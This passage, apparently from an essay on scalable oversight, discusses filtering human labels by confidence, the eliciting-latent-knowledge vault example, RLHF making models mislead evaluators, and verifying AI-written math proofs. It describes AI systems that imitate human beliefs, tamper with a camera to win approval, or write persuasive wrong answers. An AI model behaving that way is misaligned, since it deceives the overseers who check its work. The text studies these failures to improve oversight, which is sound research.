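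Researchers can also study the problem on tasks that experts can still check. Burns and colleagues mention a proposal called sandwiching, in which less capable people act as supervisors and more capable people check the results. If non-experts label medical cases and a filter keeps the confident labels, doctors can measure how much performance the student lost on the discarded cases. This would show how a filter behaves with real human confidence, though only on cases the doctors can judge.

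### Two students that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more specific way a student could fail on the missing cases. In its example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, and a prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. People watch the predicted video and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

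Some plans, such as tampering with the camera, could make the video look fine while the diamond disappears. To predict the video correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a "reporter", a part of the model trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use only scenarios in which people are confident of the answer, which amounts to a confidence filter. This could produce a reporter that translates the prediction model's information into an honest answer, or one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

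| Scenario | Diamond | Human label | Kept? | Truthful student | Imitating student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a robber in plain view | safe | safe | yes | safe | safe |
| A robber leaves with the diamond on camera | gone | gone | yes | gone | gone |
| A robber clumsily covers the camera and takes the diamond | gone | gone | yes | gone | gone |
| A robber makes the camera show a perfect false image | gone | safe, but unsure | no | gone | safe |

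The students agree on every retained case, so the training labels don't favor either one. They differ only on the case the filter removed, where a truthful answer is most useful. If training produces the imitating student, the system that operates the vault can again win approval by fooling the camera.

The objection to filtering is only partly right here, because restoring the dropped cases with their human labels would make things worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenarios. They are confident about 800 and right about all of them, but 60 of the other 200 labels are wrong. Without a filter, the truthful student disagrees with 60 labels and the imitating student with none, so training favours imitation. If the filter keeps only the 800 confident labels, both students match every label and training favours neither. If eight of those 800 labels were wrong, training would favour imitation again,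 but by 8 labels instead of 60.

A good filter therefore removes the pressure on the model to copy human mistakes, but it can't create a preference for the truth. Creating one would require correct labels for cases that fool people. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get those labels.

One approach is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label what really happened. The operator might think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera and exploit one, while the observers check only three others and see nothing wrong. A student that copied the observers would get this case wrong. But a student could match every label by imitating an ideally thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

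Another approach is to use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. Even then, explaining everything the prediction model has learned could take far more computing power than training it did. A student could imitate the best-informed person the available computing power can produce and would still fail on attacks beyond that person's understanding.

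### What might favour the truthful student

When two students fit the labels equally well, which one training produces depends on other features of the training. The truthful student may have an advantage because it only has to translate what the prediction model has already computed about the situation, while the imitating student needs a model of how people think. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the truthful student. They then looked for penalties that would make this outcome more reliable, and for a counterexample to each penalty.

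| Penalty on | Why it might favour the truthful student | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating concepts may be simpler than modelling a whole person | Translation becomes more complex as the prediction model's concepts diverge from ours |
| Computing time | The truthful student can reuse work the prediction model has done | Imitating a person may be cheap if the training questions are simple |
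| Waiting for the final video | The model may know of a theft before it knows what the camera will show | The model may know that people will be fooled before it knows whether the theft will happen |
| Working with many different prediction models | Translation depends on one model's inner workings, while imitation needs only the video | The imitating student can memorise which model it should work with and give nonsense with any other |
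| Inconsistent answers | Honest answers about similar scenarios should fit together | A student could learn to give answers that are consistent but false |

People later proposed other penalties in a contest run by the Alignment Research Center. One proposal, described in the center's *ELK prize results*, rewards answers that vary with the prediction model's internal state, because an imitating student would ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a student that uses the state to choose at random among the explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary with the state but are no more truthful.

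These counterexamples show that each method can fail, not that it probably will. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible scenario that defeats it, because they want a method that works however capable models become. An engineer who has to choose a method today might reasonably accept one that usually works.

A comment on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* raises a related objection: a model may not exploit every mistake in its rewards, because rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. If the model reports honestly at first, imperfect rewards might still strengthen that honesty. This could explain how a student trained on flawed labels becomes truthful, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular training run has produced a truthful student.

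Burns and colleagues argue more directly for optimism, saying that a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. People then only have to get the model to use what it knows, which takes less information than teaching it. Training on easy cases did this well in several of the experiments on easy-to-hard generalization. But the model may also know what the user would think the code does, and training on easy cases could get it to use either kind of knowledge.

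### Misled supervisors

In the discussion so far, the human supervisor has been unsure about the cases that fool people. But training a model on human approval can make people confident in its wrong answers, and a confidence filter then fails in a different way.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. People had a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems were right. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made their answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

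Suppose a model gives 100 answers to hard questions, 40 right and 60 wrong, and a filter keeps only the answers that people confidently approve. If people approve 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the filter keeps 50 answers, of which 64% are right. If more persuasive writing raises the approval rate for wrong answers to 50%, the filter keeps 62 answers, of which 52% are right. An engineer without the correct answers would see only that people were confident about more of the hard cases.

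The evaluators in the experiment had little time, and more careful ones would probably have caught more mistakes. But careful checking takes longer when the material is harder, and an engineer who needs thousands of labels may not be able to pay for it.

### Help for the supervisor

If people can't judge hard cases alone, AI systems might help them. Burns and colleagues describe methods in which one model criticises another's output, or breaks a problem into smaller parts that people can judge. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides. These methods usually depend on special structure in the task, such as an answer that is easier to check than to produce.

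A successful assistant would make some impossible cases solvable but hard, and some hard cases easy. The filter could then keep them without lowering its threshold. To show this, researchers have to measure both coverage and purity at each level of difficulty. Suppose people working alone are confident about 10 of 100 hard cases and right about 9 of those. With an assistant, they become confident about 60. If they are right about 54, the assistant has increased coverage without reducing purity. If they are right about 30, it has mainly made them overconfident. Researchers need the correct answers to tell these outcomes apart, so they can run the test only on cases that somebody can already solve.

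Uzunoğlu and colleagues' question-answering experiments give a rough idea of what an outside judge can add, although their supervisors were models. In one comparison, public reward models or verifiers chose which of the supervisor's labels to keep. The OLMo2-13B student averaged 78.4% accuracy with this method, up from 74.7% with randomly chosen labels, but six of the eight students did worse than with random labels. Judges trained on other people's preferences were usually poor at identifying which of this supervisor's answers were right.

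Helping the supervisor worked more consistently. When the researchers showed it five solved examples before measuring its confidence, all eight students scored 0.1 to 2.8 points higher than with the ordinary confidence filter. Solved examples might help human supervisors too, but none exist for cases that humans can't solve.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Research mathematics is already close to the point where people can't keep up with a model's output. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an internal model on 6 October 2026, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased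 Model*.

The warning soon proved justified. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

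Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack a machine check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

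People can't quickly check the rest. OpenAI acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In October, one mathematician found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), another mathematician's colleague recounts that he could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the best-known results a serious hallucination. Without an expert review or a machine check, a reader cannot tell whether the model found a real error or dismissed a correct proof it could not follow.

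Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This would filter the manuscripts by checkability instead of human confidence. If each of the 372 families has one main result, the filter would keep about 156 results and drop about 216.

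A filter that checks proofs by computer can keep cases that a confidence filter can't, because a proof passes if every step is valid, even if no mathematician can follow it. Where this kind of check exists, coverage of cases beyond human ability can be well above zero. The check can also be fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

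But selecting by checkability causes its own shift. It favours results that a person or model has managed to write in Lean. That is probably easier in fields where people have already formalised the basic definitions, and for arguments that don't rely on long chains of earlier work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. If that one was among the seven, the low share could be chance, since a random seven would include at most one verified result about 13% of the time. It could also mean that a Lean filter would drop most of what specialists in some fields care about.

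Passing a Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written paper is right, because the computer checks only the Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen believes that the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If a developer used the check as a training label for the paper, the label could be attached to an argument that the computer never checked.

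OpenAI used something more like a human confidence filter for a later result. In late October, it claimed that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This protects readers from a wrong proof, but the committee may never release a correct one that is too hard for its members to judge.

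OpenAI also published results on only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it posed to the model, or about 9%. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians can check individual proofs but can't tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on, or how often it produced a convincing but wrong argument.

Outside mathematics and some kinds of programming, computers can rarely check an answer completely. A computer can confirm that a program passes its tests, but not that the tests cover everything the user cares about. It can't confirm that medical advice suits a patient or that a policy is fair. A developer who trained the student only on checkable cases would have very reliable labels but almost none for questions like these, so the student would have to generalise from one kind of task to another, as well as from easy cases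 to hard ones.

### How closely small models resemble the human case

Using a small model in place of a human supervisor lets researchers study any pair of models on any task with known answers, and they get results quickly because they don't need to recruit people. But Burns and colleagues list two differences between this setup and human supervision that could make their results too optimistic.

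"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" lists "imitation saliency" as one difference between its experiments and the training of a future superhuman model. A superhuman model will probably understand in detail how people think, since it will have learned from vast amounts of human writing. The students in the experiments may have had no comparable understanding of how a small model makes mistakes, so imitating the supervisor was probably harder for them than imitating people would be for a superhuman model. In the vault example, a student needs a good model of human beliefs to imitate people. A student without one may answer truthfully only because it can't imitate them, so good results with small supervisors are only weak evidence about whether human labels would produce a truthful student or an imitating one.

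The types of error may also differ. Small models often fail because they lack knowledge, while experts judging a superhuman system's work might all be misled by the same persuasive argument. A student could learn that pattern of error.

The other difference is "pretraining leakage". The student was pretrained on many examples of people solving similar tasks well, and weak labels may only have to draw out what it learned from them. No such examples exist for abilities beyond any human's, so the relevant knowledge may be harder to draw out. This matters for the third premise because students lost little from missing hard cases when they seemed to have the skill already. A superhuman model might also have the skill, for example from trial and error, but have no examples of anyone using it to answer a person's question honestly.

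The supervisors in the experiments had usually trained on correct labels for the same task, which probably helped calibrate their confidence. Human experts cannot be trained this way on cases beyond human ability. The researchers also used the correct answers to choose between methods, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later to guard against overfitting to those answers. Anyone choosing a filtering threshold for a human supervisor would have no correct answers for the hardest cases.

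Having third-grade pupils provide the labels, as Burns and colleagues suggest, could close some of these gaps. The supervisors would then be people, whose way of thinking the student model has learned well from its training data, and adults could still check the results. An experimenter could record each child's confidence, filter the labels and measure what the model learned about the questions the children could not answer. This would test whether student models imitate human supervisors more readily than they imitate small models. It would not remove pretraining leakage, because the model would already have been trained on text by adults who can answer the same questions.
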